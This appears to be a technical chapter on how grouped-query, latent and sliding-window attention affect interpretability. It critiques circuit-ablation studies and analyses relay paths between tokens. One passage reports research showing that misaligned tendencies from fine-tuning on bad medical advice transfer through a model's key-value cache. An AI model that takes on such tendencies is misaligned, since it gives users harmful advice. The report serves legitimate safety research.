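A language model writes one token at a time. To process the newest token, a head compares that token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values. Later tokens cannot influence earlier ones, so the earlier keys and values never change, and the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. The cache holds $2\,n_h d_h\,l$ numbers per token, for $n_h$ heads of width $d_h$ in each of $l$ layers (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025, *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*).

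Storing keys and values takes a lot of memory in a large model. DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) has 61 layers of 128 heads, each 128 numbers wide. With ordinary attention it would store 2 million numbers per token, or about 4 MB at two bytes per number. A context of 131,072 tokens would then take 524 GB, and the chips would have to read all of it for every new token.

GQA divides the size of the cache by the number of query heads that share each key-value head. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads per layer, so its cache is a seventh of the ordinary size. MLA saves more. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer instead of 32,768, which reduces the 524 GB cache to 9 GB.

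### Grouped queries: a head with its own pattern

Let $g$ be the group that query head $h$ belongs to. Leaving out rotary position encoding, the head adds

$$a_i^h = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}^h\, W_O^h W_V^g\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij}^h = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^g\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Each query head has its own query and output matrices but shares its key and value matrices with the other heads in its group. Every query head therefore still has its own attention pattern, QK circuit and OV circuit. Two heads in a group can attend to different tokens. If they attend to the same token, they read the same value vector, but each writes it to the residual stream through its own output matrix.

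The attention layer's output is still a sum over query heads, so direct logit attribution works as it does in GPT-2. Interventions on keys and values are harder to interpret because several query heads share them. Suppose heads A and B share values, and both attend from the end of the prompt to "Mary", A with a weight of 0.9 and B with 0.5. A's output matrix turns the value vector at "Mary" into 2 units of logit difference in favour of "Mary", and B's turns the same vector into 1 unit against it.

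| Intervention | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Remove head A's output | −1.8 |
| Remove head B's output | +0.5 |
| Set the shared value at "Mary" to zero | −1.3 |
| Set only head A's copy of that value to zero | −1.8 |

Zeroing the shared value gives the sum of the two heads' opposite effects. If B's effect were as strong as A's, the sum would be zero, and a researcher might conclude that neither head used the name.

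In the TransformerLens library, a model with grouped-query attention keeps one set of keys and values per group and repeats them for the query heads only when it computes attention patterns and head outputs, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention*. A patch to the stored values therefore affects every query head in the group. The `ungroup_grouped_query_attention` setting, which appears in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py*, gives each query head its own copy, so a patch can target a single head.

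The same choice arises in circuit graphs. If a graph has separate inputs for queries, keys and values, a layer of 28 ordinary heads has 84 inputs, whereas a layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 for queries and 8 for keys and values combined. A tool that draws 84 for Qwen splits each real key or value edge into seven. The split edges help identify which query head depends on the information, but counting them as independent connections overstates the size of the circuit.

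Sharing keys and values also leaves fewer of them to inspect. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) studies how image content appears in the keys and values of vision-language models, and counts GQA as an advantage because a layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 4 sets of them instead of 28. This is reasonable when studying what the model stores about each token, but it does not help identify which of the seven query heads in a group uses which information.

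### Pythia against Qwen2.5

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) makes the stronger claim that sharing keys and values concentrates circuits in fewer heads and so makes large models easier to study. The experiments compare three Pythia models, which have ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which have GQA, on three tasks. The first is the Mary task. The second tests induction on random tokens. After a pair A B has occurred once, the model should predict B when A appears again. The third tests factual recall, using prompts such as "The capital of France is" with single-token answers.

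For each task, Venkatesh scored every head, ablated heads in order of score, and counted how many ablations it took to cut performance by 80%.

| Ablations for 80% damage | Pythia 160M / 1.4B / 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B / 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mary task | 5 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Induction | over 20 / 22 / 28 | 2 / 6 / 6 |
| Recall, facts the model knows | 135 / 36 / 4 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Recall, facts all three models know | 135 / 50 / 93 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

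Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are similar in size, but Pythia needs 22 ablations for induction and Qwen needs 6. For facts that every model in the family knows, the counts are 50 and 1. Venkatesh concludes that attention design is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is.

Some of these entries are weak evidence. Pythia-160M did far worse than chance on the induction prompts, so there was no performance to damage. Makou and colleagues did find a working copying circuit in the same model with different prompts. On the Mary task, all six models prefer the right name only slightly, with logit differences between 0.29 and 1.37, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 Small on the original prompts. In Pythia-1.4B, 80% damage is a loss of only 0.33 logits.

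### What one ablation removes

The two columns of the table probably count different things. Venkatesh writes that ablating one key-value head disables every query head that uses it. The rankings of individual heads suggest that the ablations on the Mary task worked this way. In each Qwen2.5 model, the five highest-scoring heads all belong to one group and appear in ascending order. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, they are heads 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 of layer 0. This order would make sense if ablating any head removed its whole group, so that all the heads in the group had identical scores.

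If every ablation removes a group, one ablation covers six query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two models. Six ablations in the 1.5B model then remove at most 36 query heads. They remove at least 12, because the sixth ablation was needed to reach 80% and so must have affected a new group. Counting query heads in both families gives a different picture:

| Query heads removed for 80% damage | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
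|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary task | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Induction | 22 | 12–36 | 28 | 14–42 |
| Recall, facts the model knows | 36 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Recall, facts all three models know | 50 | 6 | 93 | 7 |

The order reverses on the Mary task. For induction, the ranges include Pythia's numbers, so the difference between 22 and 6 may come entirely from the unit of counting. Qwen keeps its advantage only on factual recall, and even there Pythia-6.9B needs fewer heads on the facts it knows.

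Even if the key-value head is the natural unit in a model with GQA, as a defense of the original count might claim, these models have far fewer such units. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 56 key-value heads, while Pythia-1.4B has 384 heads, and six of 56 is a larger share than 22 of 384. Dividing the same layer into larger units always reduces the number of ablations needed, just as removing whole layers takes fewer ablations than removing heads.

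### Damage at layer 0

The recall result is also hard to interpret because of the critical head's location. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, this head is in layer 0, the first layer, which gives every token its first information about its neighbours. All later layers build on that layer's output. Qwen2.5-1.5B has only two key-value heads per layer, so ablating one removes half of the layer's attention. Recall could fail because later layers receive damaged input, even if layer 0 does nothing specific to facts.

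The results support this explanation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 6 of layer 0 scores highest on both the recall task and the Mary task. In the 7B model, the two tasks have different top heads, but both heads belong to the same group. Recalling that Paris is the capital of France has little in common with tracking which of two names occurs twice, so if both tasks depend on one group, that group more likely supplies something most tasks need than something specific to either.

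The damage on the Mary task looks partly specific. After the ablation, the logit difference in Qwen2.5-1.5B falls from 1.37 to −1.03, so the model prefers "John", whereas general confusion should bring the difference close to zero. Plausibly, the reversal happens because the group includes duplicate-token heads like those in GPT-2, and without them the model favours the name it has seen more often. But this cannot explain the failure on facts, where no name repeats.

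As a control, Venkatesh ablated a randomly chosen head from a middle layer, which did no harm and sometimes improved the result. This shows that most heads are less important than the ones in layer 0, but not that the layer 0 heads serve a particular task. A better control would ablate the same group and measure the loss on ordinary text. Replacing the group's values with their averages, instead of setting them to zero, would also keep the inputs to later layers closer to those they were trained on.

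A head can also matter for many tasks without being specific to any of them. Li and Subramani found three attention heads that were part of all six task circuits in Llama 3.2 3B, another model with GQA. One of them is an attention sink. Another attends to the body of the prompt more than 99.9% of the model's heads do, and on some tasks it concentrates on the relevant tokens, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in the Mary task. Ablating a head like this, which attends to whatever the prompt is about, would probably hurt many tasks, but we would learn little from the damage about how the model solves any of them.

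### Stability across facts

Venkatesh also reports that GQA circuits are more stable, based on Qwen's results being the same for the facts each model knows and for the facts all three models know. Pythia's top heads differ between the two sets, as does the number of ablations in its two larger models.

The two sets overlap much more for Qwen. The three Qwen models recall 230 facts in common, which is 70–86% of each model's total. The three Pythia models have only 84 in common, which is 32% of the total for Pythia-1.4B and 24% for Pythia-6.9B, but 92% for Pythia-160M. Nearly identical sets should give nearly identical results in any model, and Pythia-160M does need 135 ablations with either set. The apparent stability of GQA may therefore only reflect this overlap.

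The paper also contradicts itself about Qwen2.5-0.5B. The text says that this model needs eight ablations for recall, while the results table gives one for both sets of facts. Venkatesh describes a "phase transition" in which recall collapses to a single bottleneck between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If the table is right, the number of ablations stays the same and only the location changes, from layer 4 to layer 0. The text also attributes a 97.2% drop in Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to the loss of one key-value head, but the table's caption attributes it to the loss of all attention heads in layer 0.

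Even consistent numbers would not isolate the effect of GQA. Pythia has parallel blocks, LayerNorm and ordinary neurons, while Qwen2.5 has sequential blocks, RMSNorm and SwiGLU neurons. The families also differ in their tokenizers, training data and recall prompts, which were unfinished sentences for Pythia and in a question-and-answer format for Qwen. Venkatesh acknowledges that a controlled experiment would need matched models trained with and without GQA. *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists Olmo 3 7B under ordinary attention and Olmo 3 32B under GQA, so a closer comparison is already possible within one family, though the models differ in size.

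Research so far has not shown that sharing keys and values concentrates circuits. How concentrated a circuit appears depends on whether researchers count query heads or key-value heads, so a circuit study of a GQA model should report both.

### Patching a position instead of a head

Researchers can avoid the choice of unit by replacing everything a model has cached for a token, in all heads and layers at once. Loos and Eberle (2026) used this method in *KV-Cache Patching* to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. One model processes the prompt, and another generates the answer from the first model's keys and values. If the second model shows the fine-tuned behaviour without having been fine-tuned, the cache was enough to transfer it.

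Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-4B on 12 tasks with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights. When the original models used the fine-tuned models' key-value caches, habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred, and harmful tendencies transferred to a substantial degree. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original Qwen2.5 never did so on its own, but it did 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer. Skills such as extracting records into a structured format generally did not transfer. Giving a fine-tuned model the original model's cache removed most of the habits and tendencies, but the skills were more robust.

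Patching the cache one token at a time showed that a few positions account for most of the effect, especially the system prompt and chat template tokens, which were the same in all training examples. For harmful tendencies, patching the last prompt token alone made a large difference.

This result does not depend on how one counts heads, because the patch replaces whole groups with their contents intact. However, the method identifies only the tokens at which a behaviour enters the cache, not the layers or heads that put it there or read it later. The split between habits and skills also varies with the training setup. With a higher learning rate or full fine-tuning, the fine-tuned models depended less on their own cache.

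### Latent attention, step by step

MLA goes further than GQA and stores no keys or values for individual heads or groups. Let $x_j$ be the normalized residual stream at position $j$. In DeepSeek-V3, each layer computes

$$c_j = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_D\,x_j), \qquad k_j^R = R_j W_{KR}\,x_j$$

$$k_j^h = \begin{bmatrix} W_{UK}^h\,c_j \\ k_j^R \end{bmatrix}, \qquad v_j^h = W_{UV}^h\,c_j$$

The down-projection $W_D$ compresses 7,168 dimensions to the 512 of the KV latent $c_j$. Each of the 128 heads has its own up-projections, $W_{UK}^h$ and $W_{UV}^h$, which map the latent to a 128-dimensional key and a 128-dimensional value. All heads also share a separate 64-dimensional key for position, $k_j^R$, which the matrix $R_j$ rotates by an angle that depends on $j$. The cache holds only $c_j$ and $k_j^R$, the 576 numbers mentioned above. The earlier DeepSeek-V2 has the same proportions, with a latent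 four times as wide as a head and a positional key half as wide as a head.

Queries go through a latent of their own, with 1,536 dimensions. The model does not cache it, since it needs a query only once.

The separate positional key exists for a practical reason. As explained for QK-norm, generation is faster if the software folds the up-projection into the query and never expands the latent into keys:

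$$(W_{UQ}^h c_i^Q)^\top (W_{UK}^h c_j) = \big[(W_{UK}^h)^\top W_{UQ}^h c_i^Q\big]^\top c_j$$

Rotary encoding would put a rotation between the two matrices, and their product would no longer be fixed because the rotation depends on the distance between the tokens. DeepSeek therefore applies rotary encoding to a separate pair of vectors. Unlike QK-norm, the normalization of $c_j$ leaves the product fixed, because it comes before the up-projection and the cache stores the normalized vector.

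In DeepSeek's own tests, MLA outperformed ordinary attention despite the compression. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this surprising because the compressed matrices can express less than full ones. They suspect that the separate positional key accounts for the gain, but note that nobody has reported a test of this.

### The QK and OV circuits under compression

Multiplying out the matrices gives each head a QK and an OV circuit, as in GPT-2. With the learned normalization weights folded in, the attention score before the softmax is

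$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{192}}\left(\frac{x_i^\top M^h x_j}{\sigma_i^Q\,\sigma_j^C} + \frac{x_i^\top P_{j-i}^h\, x_j}{\sigma_i^Q}\right)$$

$$M^h = W_{DQ}^\top (W_{UQ}^h)^\top W_{UK}^h W_D, \qquad P_{j-i}^h = W_{DQ}^\top (W_{QR}^h)^\top R_{j-i}\, W_{KR}$$

where $\sigma_i^Q$ and $\sigma_j^C$ are the normalization scales of the query latent and the KV latent. The number 192 is the full width of a key, 128 + 64. The first term compares content and the second depends on the distance between the tokens. What the head copies from position $j$ is

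$$\frac{W_O^h W_{UV}^h W_D\; x_j}{\sigma_j^C}$$

So each head still has its two circuits under MLA. With the attention pattern and the recorded scale held fixed, the head is still a linear map of the residual stream, and its output still adds to those of the other heads. The extra normalization is easy to freeze because all 128 heads share one scale per token.

The difference is that the rightmost factor of $M^h$ and of the OV circuit is the same matrix $W_D$ for every head. All heads in the layer therefore read content through the same 512 directions of a 7,168-dimensional stream, about 7% of it. The positional key adds at most 64 more. With ordinary attention, the keys of 128 heads would have 16,384 reading directions, more than twice the dimension of the stream.

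This gives researchers a quick test for edges in a circuit graph. If $W_D$ maps an earlier component's output to zero, no head in the layer can receive it through the latent, whatever the up-projections are. The component can still affect the heads through the normalization scale or the positional key. Researchers can measure an output's alignment with $W_D$ as the fraction of its squared length that lies in the 512 directions, which would be about 7% for a random vector. In GPT-2, by contrast, they have to check each head separately.

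Most heads also have to read related information from the latent. There are 128 heads, and each takes a 128-dimensional key from the latent's 512 dimensions, so at most four could read entirely separate parts of it.

The individual coordinates of the latent have no special meaning. If we rotate $c_j$ and apply the opposite rotation inside every up-projection, the model computes exactly the same function, because a rotation does not change the latent's root mean square. Researchers therefore have to look for meaningful directions in the latent, as they do in the residual stream.

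### One patch, 128 heads

If a patch changes the latent by $\delta$, the keys and values change by

$$\Delta k^h = \begin{bmatrix} W_{UK}^h\,\delta \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Delta v^h = W_{UV}^h\,\delta \qquad \text{for every head } h$$

The patch changes both where the heads attend and what they copy. Suppose the latent at "Mary" is $(1, 1)$. Head A computes its attention score for "Mary" from the first coordinate and copies the second, while head B does the reverse. Each score is twice the coordinate used, and the only other token has a score of zero and nothing to copy. Each head therefore gives "Mary" 0.88 of its attention and writes 0.88.

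If a researcher sets the first coordinate to zero, head A's attention to "Mary" falls to 0.5, and so does its output. Head B attends as before but copies a zero, so its output becomes zero. The patch reduces the total from 1.76 to 0.5. The researcher cannot tell from this drop alone that the patch changed where head A attends and what head B copies.

To separate these effects, researchers can run the model in its expanded form and patch the latent only where it enters one head's key or value up-projection. The faster form used for generation does not allow this for keys, because it never computes them. Replacing $c_j$ also leaves the original prompt's positional key $k_j^R$ in place, so researchers who want to patch the token's whole cache entry must replace both $c_j$ and $k_j^R$.

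The number of key heads also depends on whether the computation is written in the expanded form or the faster one, even though both give the same output. In the expanded form, DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads with different keys and values. In the faster form, the 128 heads still have their own queries, but for each token they share one key of 576 numbers and one value of 512.

| | GPT-2 | GQA | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
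| Separate for each query head | Query, key, value and output matrices | Query and output matrices | Query and output matrices, up-projections for keys and values |
| Common to several heads | Nothing | Keys and values within a group | KV latent and positional key within a layer |
| Heads affected by patching a cached vector | 1 | One group, for example 7 | All heads in the layer, for example 128 |
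| Heads affected by patching an attention pattern or a head's output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under all three designs, a query head with its attention pattern and output remains a well-defined unit, so researchers can keep the old definition of a head when studying what it attends to and what it writes. If they are studying what information the head receives from a token, they need to specify whether they mean the cache entry itself or what the head reads from it.

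### A small latent-attention model

S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) published the only interpretability study of MLA so far, *Through the Bottleneck*. They trained a 114-million-parameter model with 24 layers of 8 heads on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on simple children's stories. Its KV latent has 128 dimensions, a quarter of the model's width. DeepSeek-V3 compresses more, with a latent one fourteenth of its width. The paper's equations also give each head its own positional key, while DeepSeek's heads share one.

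S and colleagues first asked how much of the latent the model uses. They computed the singular values of $W_D$ in each layer and counted how many it took to reach 99% of the sum of their squares. The average was 59 of 128, ranging from 44 in layer 6 to 88 in layer 15. They conclude that the latent is too large and propose smaller ones for some layers, which they estimate would save another 30% of the cache, but they have not tested this. The count describes only the weights, so a direction in which $W_D$ is weak can still matter if the up-projections amplify it.

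They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read five properties of a token from the latent and from the full residual stream. In layer 12 the accuracies were:

| Property | From the latent | From the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a story character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Identity of the token | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position in the text, in 16 bins | 21.7% | 37.2% |
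| Next token | 19.7% | 40.1% |

The latent loses more information about position than about part of speech, but measured from chance, it keeps half of the positional information that a linear probe can find in the residual stream. The probe's accuracy on position is 21.7% from the latent and only 37.2% from the residual stream itself, where chance is 6.25% because there are 16 equal bins. S and colleagues call the 21.7% near chance and interpret the result as a clean separation in which the latent holds content and discards position, but 21.7% is three and a half times the chance rate.

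The result for characters is hard to judge without knowing what share of the tokens they make up. If it were 5%, a probe that always predicted "no" would be right 95% of the time. Even if the latent held no positional information, that would not show that the positional key holds no content. The key is computed from the same residual stream as the latent, so it can carry content too.

S and colleagues measured where all 192 heads attend in 50 story passages and found five induction heads, all in layer 12. Earlier work on ordinary attention had found induction heads spread over several layers. S and colleagues suggest that the shared latent causes the difference, because heads that use the same information in their keys and values can get it most easily from the same latent.

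The idea is plausible, but the five heads are weak examples. They give only 19–25% of their attention to the tokens that an induction head should attend to, while the model's best previous-token heads score above 94% on the equivalent measure for their own task. Natural stories may contain few clear repetitions, in which case a test with repeated random tokens would better show which heads do induction. The study also covers only one training run, so the concentration in layer 12 might not appear in another.

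In their last experiment, S and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of early tokens and measured how much the latent changed in each layer. They multiplied this change by the drop in the probability of the correct next token. Layer 15 had the highest score, and they call it a semantic hub. However, the drop in probability is the same for every layer in a run, so the ranking shows only where the latent changed most in runs where the prediction got worse. S and colleagues say that this is a correlation. Activation patching would test for a causal effect by restoring the original latent in one layer and checking whether the prediction recovers.

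### Matched comparisons and larger models

The study's most serious gap is the lack of an ordinary-attention model of the same size, trained on the same data. Such a baseline would require little compute. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics*, trained an ordinary-attention model and several versions of MLA on two consumer graphics cards. All had about 130 million parameters and were trained on the same 2.2 billion tokens. The ordinary-attention model reached a perplexity of 26.89 and the best version of MLA 26.86, so compression did not measurably worsen perplexity at this size.

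Jha and Reagen compared the query and key weights of these models but did not look for circuits. With ordinary attention, 60 to 65 directions per layer stood out far more strongly than they would with random weights, while the MLA version with a shared positional key had none. This suggests that MLA changes how queries and keys relate to each other, but the evidence is weak because they analysed the full matrices for ordinary attention and only the up-projections for MLA. Their measure also pools all heads in a layer, so it can't be used to describe any single QK circuit.

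Converting an existing model would give an even closer match. Wang and colleagues' *MLAfication* turns trained models into latent-attention models by updating only the query, key and value side of attention, leaving the MLPs, embeddings and attention output matrices unchanged. Converting SmolLM-1.7B, which has ordinary attention, reduced its cache by 69%. The converted model averaged 55.0 on common-sense questions, compared with 55.4 for the original after the same amount of further training. To test whether a circuit can survive compression, researchers could look for one in the original and check whether the same heads still carry it after conversion. This would not show what circuits form in a model trained with a latent from the beginning, because the converted heads start from the original ones.

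There appears to be no circuit study of a latent-attention model larger than the one S and colleagues examined, although many large models of this kind have public weights. DeepSeek-V3 is almost 6,000 times the size of the model they studied. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are public, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses latent attention in 24 of its 93 layers.

Some of the newest designs share keys and values across layers as well as heads. According to *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Mistral's trillion-parameter model of October 2026 combines MLA with keys and values that several layers share. GLM-5.4, from November, runs its 28 middle layers twice, and on the second pass each layer attends to keys and values it selected on the first. Patching one cached vector in such a model changes what heads receive at more than one depth, so researchers can no longer assign the effect to a single layer.

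## Sliding-window attention and indirect paths between tokens

Grouped and latent attention change how a model stores earlier tokens, but every head can still read all of them. Sliding-window attention restricts what a head can read. In a local layer, the token at position $t$ attends only to the $W$ most recent positions, including its own:

$$\mathcal{A}(t) = \{\max(0,\,t-W+1),\,\dots,\,t\}$$

Local layers set the attention scores of all positions before the sliding window to minus infinity, so their softmax weights are zero. Information from those positions has to come through a global layer, which has full attention, or pass from token to token over several local layers.

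Most current designs mix local and global layers. Gemma 3 repeats a pattern of five local layers and one global layer (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*). *ZGCM-1* uses the same ratio with a 128-token window. Its global layers are the 6th, 12th, 18th, 24th and 30th of 32, so the model ends with two local layers. At a context of 256K tokens, this design reduces the key-value cache from 32 GiB to 5 GiB.

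*Muse Glimmer 30B* describes three local layers, each with a 2,048-token window, for every global layer. Its table lists only two local layers per global layer, but Meta's *Muse Glimmer* page also gives three, and the model's 52 layers divide evenly into groups of four but not of three. The model in *InfiX-V1* (2026) puts the global layer first in each group of four, so the input to every local layer can already contain information from the whole prompt.

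### How far local layers reach

One local layer can move information forward by at most $W-1$ positions. The next layer reads vectors that already include what the previous layer gathered, so it can move the same information another $W-1$ positions. Let $R_l$ be the greatest distance that information can have travelled after $l$ local layers. Then

$$R_0 = 0, \qquad R_{l+1} = R_l + (W-1), \qquad R_L = L(W-1)$$

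*Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) gives this derivation. *Post-Boundary Bridge* (Yang, 2026) proves that no choice of weights can exceed the limit.

Suppose a prompt states a fact 5,000 tokens before its last token, and each local layer has a window of 1,024 tokens. Four local layers reach back only 4 × 1,023 = 4,092 tokens, but five reach back 5,115. The fact can therefore reach the last token through five local layers, by way of four intermediate tokens, or through a single global layer.

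| Model | Local layers per global layer | Window | Reach of one run of local layers | Local layers needed for 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with Gemma 3's ratio | 5 | 1,024 | 5,115 | 5 |
| *Muse Glimmer 30B* | 3 | 2,048 | 6,141 | 3 |
| *ZGCM-1* | 5 | 128 | 635 | 40 |

ZGCM-1's 27 local layers can together carry information across at most 3,429 tokens, so information from 5,000 tokens back must pass through at least one of the model's five global layers.

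In the 1,024-token example, five full steps cover only 115 tokens more than necessary, so each relay token must lie within a band of 116 positions. The first must come 908 to 1,023 tokens later than the fact. There are still $\binom{119}{4}$, or about 7.9 million, ways to choose the four positions. A researcher who patches one position at a time may therefore find only small effects, even if the relay as a whole matters.

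### How many layers information has to wait

Reach is a property of the whole stack of layers. Yang also considers how soon a newly computed feature can influence a later token. An earlier global layer cannot carry the feature to that token, because it ran before the feature was computed.

The longest delays in Yang's analysis occur with fixed-block attention, which divides the text into blocks and lets each token attend only to tokens in its own block. With three such layers for every global layer, a feature on the last token of a block may take up to four layers to reach the next token. A sliding window moves along with the token, so the feature can reach the next token in one layer.

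Over longer distances, sliding windows also cause a wait. Suppose a feature appears at some position after layer $\ell$, and the next global layer is layer $f$. The reach formula implies that the feature can influence a token $d$ positions later after

$$\tau = \min\!\left(\left\lceil \frac{d}{W-1} \right\rceil,\; f-\ell\right)$$

further layers. In the 5,000-token example, a feature that appears just before a global layer can arrive one layer later. If it appears just after a global layer, the local route takes five layers and waiting for the next global layer takes six. In ZGCM-1, a feature that appears after layer 30 can move at most 254 tokens before the model produces its output.

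When activation patching changes the residual stream at only one position and layer, the formula gives the first layer at which the patch can affect a distant token. Before that layer, the mask guarantees that the effect is zero, whatever the model has learned.

### Attention sinks at the edge of the window

A window can also cut off the first token, which many heads use as an attention sink because their softmax weights have to add up to 1.

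Yang's formula for removing attention edges shows what happens when the sink leaves the window. Suppose a head gave a share $\mu$ of its attention to tokens that are now out of reach. Its output before they left was

$$o_{\text{before}} = (1-\mu)\,o_{\text{kept}} + \mu\,o_{\text{lost}}$$

and its output is now $o_{\text{kept}}$. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the output has grown by a factor of $1/(1-\mu)$. A head that gave its sink 80% of its attention now writes five times as much to the residual stream, although the nearby text and the head's scores for it have not changed. A researcher who compares the head on short and long prompts could mistake this growth for a response to the content.

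Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sliding-window beats linear attention* that the performance of models trained with full attention collapses when the sinks leave the window. The usual remedy, from the 2023 method StreamingLLM, is to keep the first few tokens visible at every position. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues keep four. In a model that mixes local and global layers, the global layers can read the first token even without this remedy, so a sink may disappear in one layer and persist in the next.

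Some newer models have a learned sink instead. InfiX-V1 follows gpt-oss in adding a learned term to the softmax denominator. With one learned number $b_h$ per head, the attention weights are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b_h) + \sum_{k\in\mathcal{A}(i)} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

With a learned sink, the weights on real tokens add up to less than 1, so the head can keep its output near zero without attending to any particular token. This sink cannot leave the window, so the sudden growth in output does not occur. Attention plots should include the sink's share, because rescaling the visible weights to add up to 1 would make an idle head look active. A model trained without learned sinks needs further training to use them.

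### Possible paths and paths that models use

The reach formula gives only an upper limit. Designers sometimes choose a window so that the number of layers times the window covers the whole context, which Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *RATTENTION*, call "often an inadequate heuristic". There is less agreement on how quickly influence fades:

- MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective range stays proportional to one window regardless of depth, because attention dilutes information and residual connections make distant influence decay exponentially.
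- *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) reports that the range does grow with depth, but more slowly than the formula allows.
- Yang disputes that exponential decay is inevitable, since many weak routes can add up to a strong effect.

In Yang's counterexample, each layer of a model replaces a token's vector with the average of that vector and its left neighbour's. After 20 layers, each route from a token ten positions back carries only about a millionth of the signal, but the 184,756 such routes together carry 18% of it. A circuit search that scored routes one at a time would discard all of them. Attention heads can also focus sharply on one token and pass its information on almost intact, so the argument for decay depends on what the heads have learned.

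Experiments on mixed models suggest that the global layers carry most of the information between distant tokens. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models that alternate global layers with more efficient ones. The efficient layers either had windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens or were recurrent layers, which compress the past into a state of fixed size. When the researchers limited the global layers to about 2,048 tokens without retraining, predictions that depend on distant text became much worse in every mixed model. With 2,048-token windows, the model's 18 layers could still have relayed information over more than 36,000 tokens, over twice the training length, but the model had not learned to rely on this indirect path.

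Limiting the recurrent and sliding-window layers to about 2,048 tokens changed little. If that limit applied to each layer separately, the result is informative only for the recurrent layers, because no window was longer than 2,048 tokens. In a second experiment, which gives better evidence about windows, Qiao and colleagues hid a fact in a long text and trained a classifier at each layer to identify it from the last token's vector. In the mixed models, accuracy rose almost only at global layers in the middle of the network.

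Yang compared sliding windows with a pattern of local attention whose reach grows by only 64 tokens per layer instead of 127. In 20-layer models with about 205 million parameters, the better choice depended on whether global layers were present:

| Source-retrieval accuracy (chance is 25%) | Sliding window | Shorter-reaching pattern |
|---|---|---|
| All layers local | 54.3% | 46.8% |
| Every fourth layer global | 76.5% | 81.3% |

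The longer reach helped only when the local layers had to move all the information between tokens. These figures come from one training run per design, so the order in the second row could change with another run.

Yang also discusses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which can rebuild the caches of its local layers from just the most recent window of text while keeping its global cache. Rebuilding them this way leaves out information from older text that local relays could have carried forward, but DeepSeek reports little loss of quality. The model may have learned to manage without those relays, because DeepSeek simulated part of this procedure during post-training.

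Training only with full attention does even less to prepare a model to use relays. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues limited every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to a 128-token window that included four sinks. The model's 32 layers could in principle relay information across about 3,900 tokens, but on three tasks that required finding a planted fact in a text of about 4,000 tokens, it succeeded only 9–17% of the time.

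### Retrieving a secret code from a rolling cache

DeLise and Cromelin tested whether models can still use information after its source has left the window. They gave five models a rolling cache of 512 tokens in every layer, including Muse Glimmer's global layers. When a new token arrived, they deleted the oldest keys and values but did not recompute the rest, so the remaining vectors could still contain information from deleted tokens.

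Each prompt stated a secret code, continued with unrelated notes on topics such as trees and weather, and ended by asking for the code. The researchers compared the scores of four possible answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. As a control, they gave the models only the last 512 tokens and computed everything from scratch.

When the code was one position outside these last 512 tokens, the final step could still read its cached vector, and all five models answered correctly every time. The control averaged 24.4%. One position further back, the final step could no longer read the code directly, and the models' results diverged. A second experiment used a longer phrase to introduce the code:

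| Model | Two positions outside, short phrase | Two positions outside, long phrase | Ten positions outside, long phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | 30% | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | 35% | Near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

These distances are an easy test of relaying. When the code was two positions outside the window, the next-to-last token of the prompt could still attend to it and pass it to the last token. The question is roughly ten tokens long, so even when the code was ten positions outside, at least the beginning of the question could still attend to it.

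A third, more demanding experiment used a prompt that first explained that a secret code would follow a certain marker. The marker and code appeared after a gap of 32 to 1,024 filler tokens, followed by more filler and the question. In the hardest cases, the gap was at least as long as the window, and the code was 32 to 256 positions outside the final 512 tokens. The question tokens could not attend to the code directly, so the model could only recover it from the vectors of other tokens. Muse Glimmer answered correctly 62.9% of the time and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three models stayed close to chance. With gaps shorter than the window, Muse Glimmer reached 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%.

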